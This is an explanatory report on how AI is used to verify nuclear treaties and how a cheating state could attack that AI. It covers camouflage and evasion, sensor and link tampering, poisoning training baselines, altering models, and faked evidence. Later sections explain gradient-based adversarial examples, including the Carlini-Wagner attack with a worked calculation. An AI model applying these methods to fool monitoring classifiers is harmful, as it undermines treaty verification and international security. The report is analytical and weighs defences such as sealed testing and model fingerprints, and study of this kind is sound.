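# Attacks on AI used to verify nuclear treaties, and the defences against them

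## How nuclear treaties are verified and where AI is used

Nuclear treaties restrict which states may hold nuclear weapons, how many they may deploy, and whether they may test them. Verification means gathering and judging evidence on whether a state keeps such a treaty. Much of that evidence, such as months of video from a reactor hall or a whole country's published science, is now too large for any team of analysts to go through by hand. Inspectors and governments have therefore begun to use artificial intelligence (AI), mostly models trained on examples to sort pictures, signals or text, so that people can focus on the small part of the evidence that matters.

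A state that intends to cheat has a reason to make the sorting go wrong. It could alter the images that reach a model, break into a sensor, jam a signal, supply fabricated media, or corrupt the model's training data. The damage depends on which stage of verification uses the AI and what other evidence the inspectors have.

### The three systems

*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) sorts nuclear agreements into three types: those that keep nuclear weapons from spreading to new states, those that cap the American and Russian arsenals, and those that ban test explosions. Each type has its own way of checking compliance.

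The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in Vienna checks that nuclear weapons do not spread. Its inspections, measurements and surveillance are called safeguards, and they are meant to show that nobody diverts nuclear material from power stations and laboratories to weapons. A state declares how much nuclear material it has and where. Inspectors then measure the material, compare the buildings with the layouts the state submitted, and leave behind cameras and seals (a seal is a tag that shows whether anyone has opened a container). According to the IAEA, inspectors carried out more than 3,000 verification activities in 2024, at over 1,300 facilities and other locations.

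Inspectors also have to find out whether a state left anything out of its declaration. This is harder than checking what it declared, and the record is worse. The older safeguards system concentrated on declared facilities and, as Baker recounts, repeatedly missed secret ones. Iraq came close to a weapon despite inspections, and governments strengthened the system in response. Today the IAEA compares a state's reports with the results of its own field work and with other relevant information. *AI for Nuclear Safeguards Verification* (Parada, Martindale and colleagues, 2024), a report from Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States, includes in this other information scientific papers, news, government records, trade databases, social media, commercial satellite images, and tips from other governments, which the agency assesses before relying on them.

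Under arms-limitation treaties, by contrast, two nuclear powers check each other directly, without an agency. The most recent was New START, in force between the United States and Russia from February 2011. *Inspections without Inspectors* (Morić and Korda, 2025) sets out its terms. Each side could deploy at most 700 long-range missiles and heavy bombers, carrying at most 1,550 warheads, and could own at most 800 launchers and bombers, deployed or not. The two governments exchanged data twice a year, notified each other when weapons moved, put a unique identifier on every item that counted, and promised not to interfere with each other's satellites. These satellites and a state's other remote sensors are called national technical means.

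Each side could also make up to 18 inspections a year, ten of them at active bases. At a missile base, the inspectors picked one missile, and the hosts exposed its front section with a cover over the re-entry vehicles, the cones that carry warheads back down through the atmosphere. The inspectors counted the bumps in the cover and compared the total with the number the hosts had declared. If the hosts said a bump was a non-nuclear decoy, the inspectors could check it with a radiation detector. Bombers took less effort to check because the treaty counted each one as a single warhead, whatever it carried.

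An international network of 300 sensor stations monitors for nuclear tests. A nuclear explosion sends out acoustic waves and releases particles into the air, and analysts use both to work out whether and where a test took place. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty would add on-site inspections of suspicious events, but it is not in force. The Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) reports that Chinese and American officials met quietly in 2026 to discuss an American allegation that China has resumed testing.

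Baker finds no known major failure in the strongest version of any of the three systems, and says they caught the few serious attempts at cheating on record. This is encouraging, but the record would not include violations that nobody discovered.

### Detection probability, false alarms and continuity of knowledge

Two numbers describe how good a check is, whether a person or a program makes it. Detection probability is the chance that a violation of a given size raises an alarm. The false alarm rate is the share of innocent cases that raise an alarm. Detection probability depends on the size of the violation, so a check that reliably catches a large theft may be close to useless against a small one.

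Suppose an inspector measures a plant's nuclear material with a normally distributed error of standard deviation σ, and raises an alarm whenever the account is short by more than 1.65σ. If nothing is missing, about 5% of checks still trigger the alarm. If someone has removed 1.65σ of material, the alarm goes off half the time, and the chance of detection reaches 95% only when about 3.3σ is missing. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but misses more thefts, and lowering it does the reverse. Reducing both kinds of error at once requires better measurement or a second source of evidence.

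Machine learning doesn't get around this problem. *AI/ML Applications for Nuclear Material and Control at SNL* (Shoman, 2024) summarises work on it at Sandia National Laboratories (SNL), another American government laboratory. When models are trained without examples of theft, measurement uncertainty limits how small a loss they can detect. Examples of abnormal behaviour improve the models, but they are hard to obtain because real diversions are rare.

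False alarms matter more as checking becomes automatic. Suppose a program gives one verdict per day for each of the 1,300 locations above, with a false alarm rate of 1%. It would produce 13 false alarms a day, or about 4,700 a year, more than the number of field activities the IAEA carried out in 2024. The 1% is invented, and real systems do not produce one verdict a day, but even a low error rate produces many false alarms in a large stream of data. Someone therefore has to lower the program's sensitivity or have a person screen out the false alarms, and a cheating state can try to exploit either choice.

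Repeated inspections raise the chance of detecting a violation. If a state has 400 missiles and has put extra warheads on ten of them, inspectors who examine ten missiles at random each year have about a 23% chance of finding at least one altered missile in the first year. If they make a new random selection each year, that chance rises to about 72% over five years. New START worked in roughly this way. Morić and Korda write that verification under the treaty depended on noticing inconsistencies over the long run, and rarely on catching a specific act of deception.

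Continuity of knowledge means unbroken assurance that nothing changed between one inspection and the next. Inspectors measure a container once, seal it and leave a camera running. On the next visit they check the seal and the footage, and if both are in order, the old measurement still counts. This saves them from remeasuring every container on every visit, though they may have to measure again if, for example, the camera was off for a month.

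Iran shows what happens when the IAEA loses continuity of knowledge. Dünya's *UAEA'dan İran uyarısı* (2026) reports that the agency's director general, Rafael Grossi, told its General Conference in September 2026 that it had withdrawn its inspectors from Iran and had done no verification on the ground there for more than six months, apart from one inspection at the Bushehr power plant in June. He had said repeatedly for over a year that the agency lacks continuity of knowledge about Iran's stock of uranium enriched to as much as 60%. Better analysis of old footage cannot fill that gap, so inspectors have to return and measure the stock.

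### What AI does in safeguards

The clearest official account is the IAEA's *Artificial Intelligence for Nuclear Verification* (2025), which came out of a workshop with thirty outside experts in Vienna in January 2025. It says AI already saves effort in reviewing surveillance footage and in finding and ranking relevant material in open sources. It also says AI cannot replace the agency's analysts and inspectors or recommend safeguards conclusions. Grossi made a similar point about AI in general in July 2026, saying that the final decision must stay with a human being, according to RIA Novosti's *Гросси призвал при развитии ИИ оставить решения за человеком* (2026).

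Video review is the best-developed use of AI in verification. Most footage from a storage hall shows nothing happening, but a reviewer has to go through all of it to find the few segments in which something moves that shouldn't. Sandia built an algorithm for this and trained it only on normal activity, so it flags whatever departs from the usual pattern. Shoman reports that Sandia has handed it over to the IAEA. With this design, nobody needs to collect examples of every possible violation in advance. However, the model learns what is normal from footage of what the plant's operators do every day, and the inspected state has considerable influence over that.

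A missed violation does far more harm than an unnecessary review. Sokolov (2021), in *Summary of the Working Group on AI for Safeguards Verification*, made this point for the IAEA's technical staff, writing that training AI for video surveillance has to penalise misses in particular. This penalty leads to more false alarms, which a human reviewer then clears. The IAEA still lists a more ambitious version as something to explore, in which models that handle both images and text would detect unexpected movements of nuclear material.

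Stocks of spent reactor fuel, which contains plutonium, keep growing, and inspectors need to confirm that the assemblies in a storage pond are what the operator says they are. They can record the gamma rays that an assembly gives off, or photograph the faint blue glow (Cerenkov light) that its radiation produces in the water. Computer simulations supply the data for training a model to interpret either signal. Sokolov reported in 2021 that such models were sometimes as accurate as traditional instruments, but not accurate enough to decide on their own. The working group liked that physics can justify the models' output. If a model flags an assembly as suspect, an expert can check whether the radiation looks wrong.

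The IAEA bought 556 satellite images in 2017 and 1,768 in 2023. The main technique for analysing them is change detection, in which software lines up two images of the same place from different dates and compares them pixel by pixel or object by object. An analyst then checks whether any new building or excavation appears in the state's declaration. Parada and colleagues say that the agency uses machine learning to help with this kind of analysis, but they also list satellite imagery among the achievable near-term uses, which suggests that the help is still partial. The obstacle is a shortage of labelled data, because an expert has to mark up each training image by hand and few images exist of actual secret nuclear sites. The IAEA workshop recommended that the agency build its own benchmarks for satellite analysis, to see how models perform under safeguards conditions before anyone relies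 on them.

Open-source work starts with a tool that continuously crawls the web and collects material for analysts to review and tag. The IAEA has prototyped two additions. One ranks new documents by predicted relevance, and the other sorts them by the step of nuclear fuel production they concern. Both are modest aids, but analysts may never read a document at the bottom of the list, so the ranking can in effect determine what gets reviewed.

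Large language models, the technology behind chatbots, are further from use. Parada and colleagues favour retrieval-augmented generation, in which software finds relevant passages in the agency's own library and gives them to the model along with the question, so that the analyst can trace an answer back to a document. This reduces but does not eliminate the models' tendency to produce plausible falsehoods, which the IAEA's workshop report treats as built into the technology.

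| Task | Stage | Source and date |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Review of surveillance video | In use, with a human reviewer | IAEA, 2025 |
| Finding and ranking open-source documents | In use | IAEA, 2025 |
| Change detection on satellite images | Partly in use, benchmarks still to come | Parada and colleagues, 2024 |
| Checks of spent fuel | Trial, not accurate enough to decide alone | Sokolov, 2021 |
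| Digital assistant that reads seals for inspectors in the field | Prototype | Shoman, 2024 |
| Detection of missing material from plant sensor data | Research | Shoman, 2024 |
| Prediction of faults in surveillance equipment | Proposed | IAEA, 2025 |
| Language models that answer from the document library | Proposed | Parada and colleagues, 2024 |
| Counting bombers on radar images | Demonstrated at an air base, proposed for a treaty | Morić and Korda, 2025 |

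The table does not include the test-ban network. A trained classifier is a natural tool for distinguishing the seismic signals of nuclear tests from those of earthquakes and quarry blasts. But the IAEA, Oak Ridge and Sandia documents deal with safeguards, and they don't show how far this use of AI has come.

### Counting weapons without inspectors

The last row of the table covers a plan to replace New START. Because Russia will not accept regular on-site inspections, Igor Morić, a physicist at Princeton, and Matt Korda of the Federation of American Scientists propose keeping New START's limits, resuming the data exchanges and notifications, and checking compliance by satellite. Satellites alone would not be enough, so each state would also take agreed steps, which they call cooperative technical means, to make its weapons easier for the other's sensors to see and count. The arrangement could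 be a treaty or an informal understanding, and other nuclear powers could join later.

Some verification needs little cooperation from the country being monitored. Missile silos can be spotted in satellite images because digging them produces a lot of spoil, about 1,100 cubic metres for an American Minuteman silo, and because silo fields look much alike in every country. In 2021, analysts outside government used satellite images to find hundreds of new silos in northern China within two months.

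It is harder to check whether a silo holds a missile. Under the plan, the inspecting state would name a silo and a time window, and the host would open the silo door as a satellite passed over. The host would also open the hatches of submarines in port this way. To let the inspecting state count warheads, the host would remove the shroud from a missile that state had picked and leave the re-entry vehicles in view. The states could instead agree to count a fixed number of warheads for each type of missile, as New START did with bombers.

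AI comes in at two points, the first of which is monitoring bombers. Radar satellites, which produce images at night and through cloud, would watch the air bases, and an algorithm would detect, classify and count the aircraft. When the sky cleared, the system would direct sharper optical satellites to the same base to read codes painted on the wings or fuselage, and analysts would compare the codes with a shared database. Morić and Korda illustrate the first step with 2020 radar images of Dyagilevo, a Russian air base, in which software detected and classified airplanes and helicopters. The example shows that the step is possible, but not how reliably the software would detect aircraft under a treaty, especially if the host were trying to fool it.

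The second point is storage sites, where the proposal would have software scan phase data from radar satellites and alert analysts to unusual movement near warhead bunkers. The phase of a returning radar pulse depends on the exact distance between the satellite and the ground. If nothing disturbs the surface between two passes, the phase pattern stays coherent. A truck that drives across it leaves a track of lost coherence, even where an ordinary photograph shows nothing. The IAEA already uses this effect to look for undeclared activity at nuclear facilities. The host would help by covering access roads with compacted sand or laying metal chains across them, because a passing truck would shift either one.

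Morić and Korda are frank about what this cannot confirm:

- Satellites cannot tell a nuclear warhead from a decoy, so a count of re-entry vehicles gives an upper limit only.
- It is unknown whether commercial images can show with high confidence that an open silo is loaded. In one image of a submarine, with a resolution of 30 centimetres, the shapes in the open tubes could be missile canisters or protective water seals.
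- A host could put an inflatable dummy or a cover in a silo to make it look full or empty. Sharper government satellites help, as would lights in the silo or a radar reflector in an empty one.
- Satellite orbits are predictable. Loading one large Russian missile takes about 12 hours, so a state could try to do it between passes unless images come more often than that.
- Movements of only a few warheads would probably escape notice.

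Their overall claim is less consistent. They write that the scheme could offer the same transparency as New START if everyone cooperated, but shortly afterwards concede that it would at first be less likely to detect violations than a regime with inspections. The second statement fits the list of limits better. Small build-ups would be much easier to hide than large ones, which would be hard to conceal, and the regime would depend heavily on the host's willingness to open doors and paint codes. Morić and Korda accept this dependence but argue that a refusal to cooperate is itself a warning sign, and a better one than most of what inspectors found on site.

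Some real-world evidence supports the optimistic part. In January 2025, nearly two years after Russia suspended its participation in New START, the US government stated with high confidence that Russia had not engaged in large-scale activity above the treaty's limits. It reached that judgement without inspections, but the judgement is little evidence of whether Russia had added a few warheads to existing missiles.

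### The end of New START

Russia suspended its participation in the treaty in February 2023, and the United States responded by withholding its own data, notifications and access. On-site inspections had already stopped; Morić and Korda record none since 2021. In September 2025 President Putin offered to keep to the limits for a year after the treaty expired if the United States did the same. The treaty expired in February 2026, and no successor agreement followed.

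The first leader-level talks on nuclear arms control since the expiry took place on 19 November 2026, when Xi Jinping hosted Putin and Donald Trump in Shenzhen. Their statement, published in full in Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), has two sentences on nuclear weapons. One reaffirms that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought, and the other promises a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing proliferation. The declaration contains no limits and does not mention verification. It also sets no deadline or format for the dialogue, as Gulf News' *'No winners in nuclear war'* points out.

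Accounts differ on whether China has changed its position on nuclear limits. It has long refused to discuss them until the two larger powers make deep cuts, and Kang reports in *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit* that it still insists on this. The Arms Control Association noticed that Xi's published remarks for the summit omitted the condition. Trump told Fox News the same morning that the Chinese would stop building if the United States gave up 2,000 weapons, and that this would be hard for him to do. Until some agreement follows, there is no treaty for the bomber-counting software to help verify, and a cheating state would in practice mostly face the IAEA's AI.

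## What a cheating state can see, touch and supply

A state that breaks a nuclear treaty can attack verification with four aims. It can hide the violation, so that no alarm goes off. It can let the alarm go off and offer an innocent explanation. It can blind the inspectors, who then know they have lost sight of something but not what happened in the meantime. And it can discredit true evidence, so that other governments don't act on it.

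Each aim exploits a different weakness. Hiding a violation lowers the probability of detection. An innocent explanation works best where false alarms are common, because inspectors clear many harmless cases and the state only has to make its violation look like one of them. Blinding the monitoring system breaks continuity of knowledge, and the state can blame a power cut. Discrediting the findings can work by confusing the politicians and the public who hear them, even if no inspector is fooled.

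### Six points of attack at one missile base

Suppose a treaty allows a state 24 mobile missile launchers at a certain base, and the state keeps 30. The inspecting state photographs the base by satellite and, under the treaty, has a camera at the gate. Its software, trained on older pictures of the base and on the host's own declarations, counts launchers and flags unusual traffic. The host has six launchers to conceal and could intervene at any of these points:

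| Point of attack | What the host does | What it gains |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Scene | Covers six launchers, or changes their outline so that the software classifies them as trucks | The count stays at 24 |
| Sensor | Breaks into the gate camera and makes it replay a quiet night | Launchers leave without a record |
| Link | Jams the camera's transmission, or substitutes other footage on the way | A gap in the record, or a false record |
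| Training data | Parks launcher-sized trucks at the base for years and declares them harmless | The software learns to ignore vehicles of that size |
| Model | Gets into the inspectors' network and alters the trained software | A wrong count from correct pictures |
| Published evidence | Circulates fake pictures of extra launchers that experts soon expose | A genuine picture looks like one more forgery |

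*Adversarial Machine Learning*, a talk by the Sandia researcher Kegelmeyer (2023), classifies attacks differently. An attacker can subvert a model by changing its training data or the model itself, evade it by changing the input, make it reveal sensitive information, or apply machine learning to a hostile purpose such as deepfakes. This classification covers the model well but omits the camera and the cable, which a state could also attack. Kegelmeyer points out that an attack on a machine-learning system may need no adversarial machine learning. For example, a state could hide an object under a tarpaulin, which is cheaper than a computed camouflage pattern. Sorting attacks by where they occur also shows who can defend what. A seal on the camera housing protects the sensor but does not stop a state from covering the object it films.

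### The host as attacker

Kegelmeyer asks anyone who studies an attack to write down the adversary's goal, knowledge, capabilities, costs and strategy. By this standard, he finds most early research on evasion attacks unrealistic. It assumed an attacker who knew every parameter of the model and could change any pixel by any amount, as long as a person would not notice. A state hiding launchers cannot edit the pixels in a foreign satellite's picture, but in other ways it is much better placed than an ordinary hacker.

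A cheating state owns the site, so it decides what stands where and when the doors open. It can also buy commercial satellite images of its own base, as anyone can, and adjust the camouflage until it works. Vaynman (2021), in *Better Monitoring and Better Spying*, warns that this knowledge could help a state build decoys that imitate the physical properties satellites detect. In 1979, American officials already feared that the Soviet Union had obtained secret details of US reconnaissance satellites, and congressional leaders asked whether satellites could still verify the SALT II arms treaty.

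The state also hosts the inspectors' equipment, which may stand in its buildings for months between visits. It supplies much of the data too. Vaynman notes that the baseline in arms control usually comes at least partly from the monitored state's own disclosures, and that a model may be particularly vulnerable if its training data come from an adversary. The state can begin shaping what looks normal at a site years before it breaks any rule.

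However, the state has to keep up the deception in every channel that covers the violation, for as long as the violation lasts, while inspectors need to find only one inconsistency. The state also cannot act anonymously on its own territory. If the gate camera fails on the night that launchers move, inspectors will suspect the host.

A third party that wants to wreck the treaty, such as a rival government, would try to cause a false alarm. It has no access to the base, so it would work through the data link, the inspectors' network or published images. One believable accusation just before a decision could be enough. Vaynman, writing about states that cover their own tracks, says analysts will eventually expose a fake image, but governments may have to decide before then. The same delay would help a third party. The accused state would be innocent and would normally want to help disprove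 the charge, though this might require opening a site that it keeps secret for legitimate reasons. Its own records, which inspectors would otherwise distrust, would then become useful evidence. A guilty state could also claim that a third party planted the evidence against it. All this is inferred from incentives, not from known cases.

### White-box and black-box knowledge

How easily an attacker can evade a model depends on what it knows about it. Kegelmeyer distinguishes three levels:

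- With white-box knowledge, the attacker knows every parameter of the model.
- With black-box access, it can only submit inputs, and gets back a confidence score for every class.
- With strict black-box access, it gets back only the most likely class.

Suppose the host uses netting to disguise a launcher from a classifier. With white-box knowledge, it can calculate which changes to the outline would most lower the score for "launcher". With black-box access, it has to experiment. If one arrangement of netting lowers the score from 0.9 to 0.7, the host keeps it and tries another change. With strict black-box access, the host sees only the label, which stays "launcher" until it changes to "truck". The host can't tell whether it is getting closer, so it needs many more attempts.

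A real inspected state often has less than this. It cannot submit pictures to software in Vienna or in a foreign intelligence agency, and can only watch whether inspectors start asking questions. It can learn little even from their silence, because states hesitate to reveal a violation they have detected when this would expose their intelligence methods, as shown in work by Allison Carnegie and Austin Carson that Vaynman cites.

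Explanations make a model easier to attack. Kegelmeyer gives the example of a system that distinguishes enemy vehicles from friendly ones and from a school bus. If it outputs all its scores, an attacker may be able to use them to reconstruct secret training images. Outputting only "enemy tank" makes the images safer, but then nobody can tell whether the tank scored 0.7, or 0.4 with the bus at 0.2. Inspectors face the same choice when they want to justify an accusation to the accused state.

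### The dilemma of disclosure

The difficulty can be set out in steps:

1. A state will not accept an accusation that rests on a model it may not examine.
2. Examining the model gives the state white-box knowledge of it.
3. White-box knowledge makes the model easier to evade.
4. So the more acceptable a model is to the states it checks, the easier it is for them to evade.

The evidence for the first step is mostly indirect. *Establishing Ethical Guidelines for Applying Artificial Intelligence to IAEA Safeguards* (Murphy and Barr) reports on a September 2022 workshop on what IAEA member states might want from such systems. The fifteen participants expected states to ask how the AI operates and to worry about false accusations, bias and the handling of their data. But all the participants came from the US Department of Energy's side, so this is an American guess about other governments. *AI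 Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) gives a reason to expect resistance. Treaty verification relies on physical measurements that trained experts can check for themselves, whereas methods for explaining a neural network from the inside do not yet produce evidence that all experts would accept.

Still, the first step is too strong as a general rule. Governments already judge each other using satellites and software that they never show to the accused. Where a model only picks out video for review, the accusation rests on the video, which inspectors can show. A state has a strong claim to examine the model only where the model's output is itself the evidence.

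The third step gets the direction of the effect right, but the size is uncertain. Kegelmeyer writes that vulnerabilities "thrive on model knowledge", and *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) says that machine-learning systems remain vulnerable to adversarial attack and that some experts expect this to continue without focused effort. But an attack is harder to carry out at a missile base than in a computer file, because the host has to build the alteration out of paint and netting, and it has to work from several angles, in different weather and perhaps on radar too.

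The second step is the one inspectors can try to get around, by letting a state examine a model without learning everything about it. There are four main candidate methods for doing this.

In **sealed joint testing**, both sides load the model onto a sealed machine. Each feeds in test cases that it prepared in secret, and the machine outputs only an overall score. The inspected state learns how often the model raises false alarms, but gets very little help with evasion. However, a good overall score can conceal a specific flaw. Kegelmeyer cites a case in which researchers edited the weights (the numbers learned in training) of a face-recognition network. The network was still 99.35% accurate overall, but it identified new pictures of Morgan Freeman as Scarlett Johansson 91.51% of the time. A state that suspects the model has a hidden bias against it would have to guess which test would expose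 the bias.

**Published code with secret weights.** The state can read the program and the training method but not the weights. If it also knows the training data, some of which it supplied, it can train a similar model and practise its attacks on that. A cryptographic method called a zero-knowledge proof could show that a verdict came from the agreed weights without disclosing them, but it would not show that the verdict is correct. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) notes that earlier proofs of this kind do not hide a model's architecture, but this hardly matters if the code is public.

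A **cryptographic fingerprint** is a short number calculated from the whole model file, and changing even one weight changes the number. The two sides record it when they test the model and check it again before use. This stops the host from substituting a model that overlooks launchers, and the inspectors from substituting one that extracts extra secrets. It also helps with a problem that *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) raises for treaties on AI itself, which is how to be confident that the model in use is the one developers trained. But the fingerprint does not show that the agreed model was any good, and both sides have to trust the machine that calculates it.

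**Random choice between identical machines.** The host supplies ten machines. The inspectors choose one at random to use and take the other nine apart. If disassembly always reveals tampering, a host that tampers with one machine succeeds one time in ten, and a host that tampers with two or more is always caught. The protection is much weaker if the tampering is hard to see. If each examination has only a 10% chance of revealing it, a host that tampers with all ten machines escapes about 39% of the time (0.9⁹). Random choice also doesn't protect against the model's own blind spots, because identical machines run the same model.

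These measures work best together. Testing shows how the model usually behaves, the fingerprint ties the test results to one file, and random choice protects the hardware. A state could reasonably accept a model on these terms without seeing the weights. The state would still have no explanation for a particular accusation, so the inspectors would need to show it other evidence, such as a photograph or the result of a visit.

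### Better monitoring and better spying

States also have reason to distrust AI in verification because it may find out too much. Vaynman and Andrew Coe had earlier described a trade-off between transparency and security. Monitoring has to reveal enough to expose cheating, but not so much that it helps the other side in a war. Some information does both. For example, a state that shows there are no banned weapons at its bases also reveals where the bases are, which helps the other side target them.

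Satellites largely avoid this problem, because governments would photograph each other's bases with or without a treaty. For monitoring that needs the host's consent, Vaynman's test is what she calls demonstrable control, meaning that the inspecting side can limit what a tool collects and prove that limit to the host. Human inspectors only partly pass, because the host controls where they walk but not where they look, and cannot check what they remember. A fixed camera with an agreed resolution meets the test better.

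AI does badly on this test. A state used to have a fair idea of which details it needed to hide. Once the other side can use AI to combine information from many sources, any seemingly harmless detail in an inspection video might help reveal a secret. The inspecting side could reassure the other by disclosing its algorithm, but its own military may use the same techniques, so disclosure would harm both sides. Vaynman concludes that AI makes agreements easier where satellites alone can verify them, makes cooperative monitoring harder, and on balance makes agreements less likely.

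The trade-off is real, but this forecast is speculative because Vaynman was applying a framework to tools that treaties did not yet use. She calls for research to measure the opposing effects. There is some historical evidence for each side. American and Soviet inspection teams routinely had an intelligence component, which both governments quietly accepted. According to Baker, nuclear powers also agreed to share the locations of their nuclear bases and tolerated inspectors close to sensitive information. But the United States left the Open Skies Treaty, which allowed observation flights, in November 2020, after a debate in which critics claimed that Russia was using the flights to study American infrastructure.

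The trade-off helps a cheating state hide violations, because states that comply with a treaty also have secrets to protect. Netting over a vehicle doesn't prove a violation, and a state that refuses to let inspectors' software into a building may only be protecting those secrets.

Vaynman suggests relying more on public satellite data, developing AI tools jointly with the other side, and helping compliant states prove their good behaviour. The last idea resembles demonstrative verification, which the *Demonstrative Verification Report* (2025) from UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, describes as states using open data to prove their compliance without a formal treaty. This suits honest states, but a dishonest one would choose which data to publish. Joint development could build trust, but the state later inspected would know how the model works internally.

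### Warheads behind an information barrier

The dilemma is sharpest when nobody may look at the evidence. If a future treaty counts the warheads that states dismantle, the host will have to prove that each object is a real warhead, but the radiation measurements that would prove it also reveal the design. A device called an information barrier can take the measurement and show the inspector only a yes or no. It often compares the object with a template, which is a warhead that both sides accept as real. *Nuclear Disarmament Verification via Resonant Phenomena* (2017) suggests taking the template at random from a deployed missile during a surprise visit, because a state that relies on nuclear deterrence can be expected to put real warheads on its missiles.

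Both sides have to trust the device. The inspector fears a trapdoor that makes it approve a fake, and the host fears a hidden channel that leaks the weapon's design. According to *Resolving the Information Barrier Dilemma* (Philippe, Glaser and colleagues, 2014), the host is likely to supply the parts and load the software even if the two sides designed the device together. Once the device has measured a classified object, the inspector generally may not examine it again. Random selection of parts protects against swaps during assembly and shipping, but not against changes to the chemical treatment of the transistors, which were undetectable at the time, or against tampering that takes effect only under the conditions of the real inspection. Philippe and colleagues accept that a British-Norwegian project showed that strong information barriers are possible, but doubt that any electronic barrier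 would convince a truly sceptical party.

One proposed measurement never records the secret, and marbles can show how it works. Alice has two cups and wants to prove to Bob that both hold the same number of marbles, X, without telling him X. She prepares two buckets, each with 100 − X marbles. Bob decides at random which cup is emptied into which bucket, then counts the marbles in each bucket. If Alice is honest, he finds 100 in both and learns nothing about X. If the cups differ, at least one bucket won't hold 100 at least half the time, however she prepared them. If she cheats in five rounds, Bob has at least a 1 − 1/2⁵ chance, or about 97%, of catching her.

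In the warhead version, the cups are the template and the object under inspection, and the buckets are two sets of neutron detectors that store counts without electronics. The host preloads each set with the negative of the expected image, and the inspector chooses which set goes with which object. If the objects match, the preload and the measurement add up to an agreed number, N, at every detector, so the final image is uniform.

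Random noise could still leak information, so the host preloads noisy counts. The sum of two independent Poisson-distributed counts is also Poisson-distributed, with a mean equal to the sum of their means. Every detector therefore shows a mean of N and a standard deviation of √N, whatever the warhead looks like inside. In simulations, N = 1,000 was enough to reveal the removal or replacement of a large part of the material, and higher counts make the test more sensitive. A mismatch may reveal part of the secret in the image, which discourages cheating but means that an honest mistake could reveal it too.

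Engel and Danagoulian showed in an experiment that another physically encrypted method is feasible (*A physically cryptographic warhead verification system using neutron induced nuclear resonances*, 2019). Neither method needs a neural network to reach a verdict, so there is no model to disclose.

*Verification Technical Scheme for Deep Learning Algorithm* (Lyu et al., 2025), from the China Institute of Atomic Energy, returns to using a trained model. The model replaces the template, because inspectors cannot be sure that a template is genuine and it might leak secrets. The host declares its nuclear material. Both sides then simulate thousands of measurements, or as many as they need, train a network on them and jointly seal the program. During an inspection, neutrons from the object pass through a plastic wall with 400 holes, 60% of which the host has filled in a pattern that the inspector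 does not know. An array of 1,024 detectors records the neutrons that come through, and the network is used to determine whether the object contains enough weapons-grade uranium.

In the simulations, readings changed clearly when the uranium was 49% enriched instead of 96.3%, or when 4 of the 12 kilograms were missing. Lyu and colleagues give no error rate for the network and did not test it on physical objects. They also want loose uranium of the right mass and enrichment to pass as a warhead, since this shows that the network does not depend on the secret design. This is a serious gap for a disarmament treaty, because a host with spare uranium could submit it instead and keep the warhead.

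Training the network together gives both sides reason to trust it, but it also gives the host white-box knowledge of it. The host can make only limited use of this knowledge, because a fake still has to produce the right pattern of neutrons. Digital Watch's *China creates AI to detect real nuclear warheads* reports that the project had overcome the first of three obstacles, training on secret data, but still had to win military approval without leaks and persuade sceptical countries such as the United States.

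## Images and objects altered so that a classifier misses them

In an evasion attack, a state alters an image, or the object in it, to make a trained model misjudge what the image shows, without changing the model. Netting over a launcher hides it from both people and software, whereas these alterations can be too faint for a person to notice. If software sorts the images first, analysts may never open the ones it doesn't flag.

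### How a small change flips a verdict

A classifier receives a picture as a long list of brightness values, computes a score for each class, and outputs the class with the highest score. Anyone who has the model can also calculate, for each pixel, how much a score would rise or fall if that pixel became slightly brighter. These rates make up the gradient. Developers use the same kind of calculation in training to correct the model's errors by adjusting its weights. An attacker can use the gradient to adjust the pixels until the classifier outputs the wrong class, without changing the weights.

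According to Wendt's 2022 Sandia position paper, *Counter-Adversarial Machine Learning is a Critical Concern*, the first widely cited success was a single-step attack by Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy. It changes every pixel slightly in whichever direction makes the correct answer less likely, which is often enough to cause a misclassification. Later attacks take many smaller steps, aim for a chosen wrong class, or do not need the model's gradient.

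A change too small to see can fool a classifier because tiny effects from many pixels add up. Take a black-and-white picture of 720 by 720 pixels (518,400 in all) and a simple model whose score for "container" is a weighted sum of the pixels. Suppose making one pixel lighter by one brightness level out of 255 moves the score by 0.0001, up for some pixels and down for others. Random noise that shifts every pixel by one level typically moves the score by about 0.07, because the effects mostly cancel. If an attacker instead chooses the direction of each one-level shift to lower the score, it falls by about 52, which is 720 times as far. Both pictures look unchanged to a person. Real networks are more complicated than a weighted sum, but they often behave much like one over very small changes.

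Sandia's experiments on safeguards images used an attack from Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*. It looks for the smallest change that produces a chosen wrong verdict, by minimising

‖δ‖² + c · f(x + δ)

where

f(x + δ) = max(best score of any other class − score of the chosen class, −κ)

- x is the original picture and δ is the change to each pixel, so x + δ is the altered picture. Every pixel has to stay between black and white.
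- ‖δ‖² measures the size of the change: square the change to each pixel and add up the squares.
- f is a penalty for failure. As long as another class leads the chosen one, f equals that lead. Once the chosen class is ahead by κ, f stops falling and a bigger change gains nothing.
- κ is the margin the attacker wants. Zero is enough to flip the label. A larger margin makes it more likely that the picture will also fool a different model.
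- c sets how heavily the penalty counts against the size of the change.

Suppose the classifier scores "container" 3 points above "oil drum", and a change of size d in the most harmful direction cuts that lead by 2d. With κ = 0, the attacker minimises d² + c(3 − 2d) for as long as "container" leads, which gives d = c. With c = 0.5, the change is 0.5, "container" still leads by 2, and the attack fails. With c = 1.5, the change is 1.5 and the lead is gone. Raising c further leaves the change at 1.5, so the attacker tries several values of c and keeps the smallest that works. With a margin of κ = 1, the attacker would need a change of 2.

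Carlini and Wagner's attack broke defensive distillation, the training method it was designed to defeat, which had cut the success rate of earlier attacks from 95% to 0.5%. In an extreme case, they changed how a large network trained to recognise everyday objects classified an image by altering only the last binary digit of each pixel value, a change of one brightness level.

### Sandia's experiments

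*Deep Deception* (Farley, Gastelum and Shead, 2022), a presentation on AI for IAEA safeguards, showed the attack on a model that recognises hyperboloid cooling towers, the tall towers with a narrow waist at many power stations. The attack made the model stop labelling one picture of a tower as a tower and start labelling another picture as one. The same method can therefore hide a building or cause a false alarm. The presentation gave these as examples and did not report a success rate.

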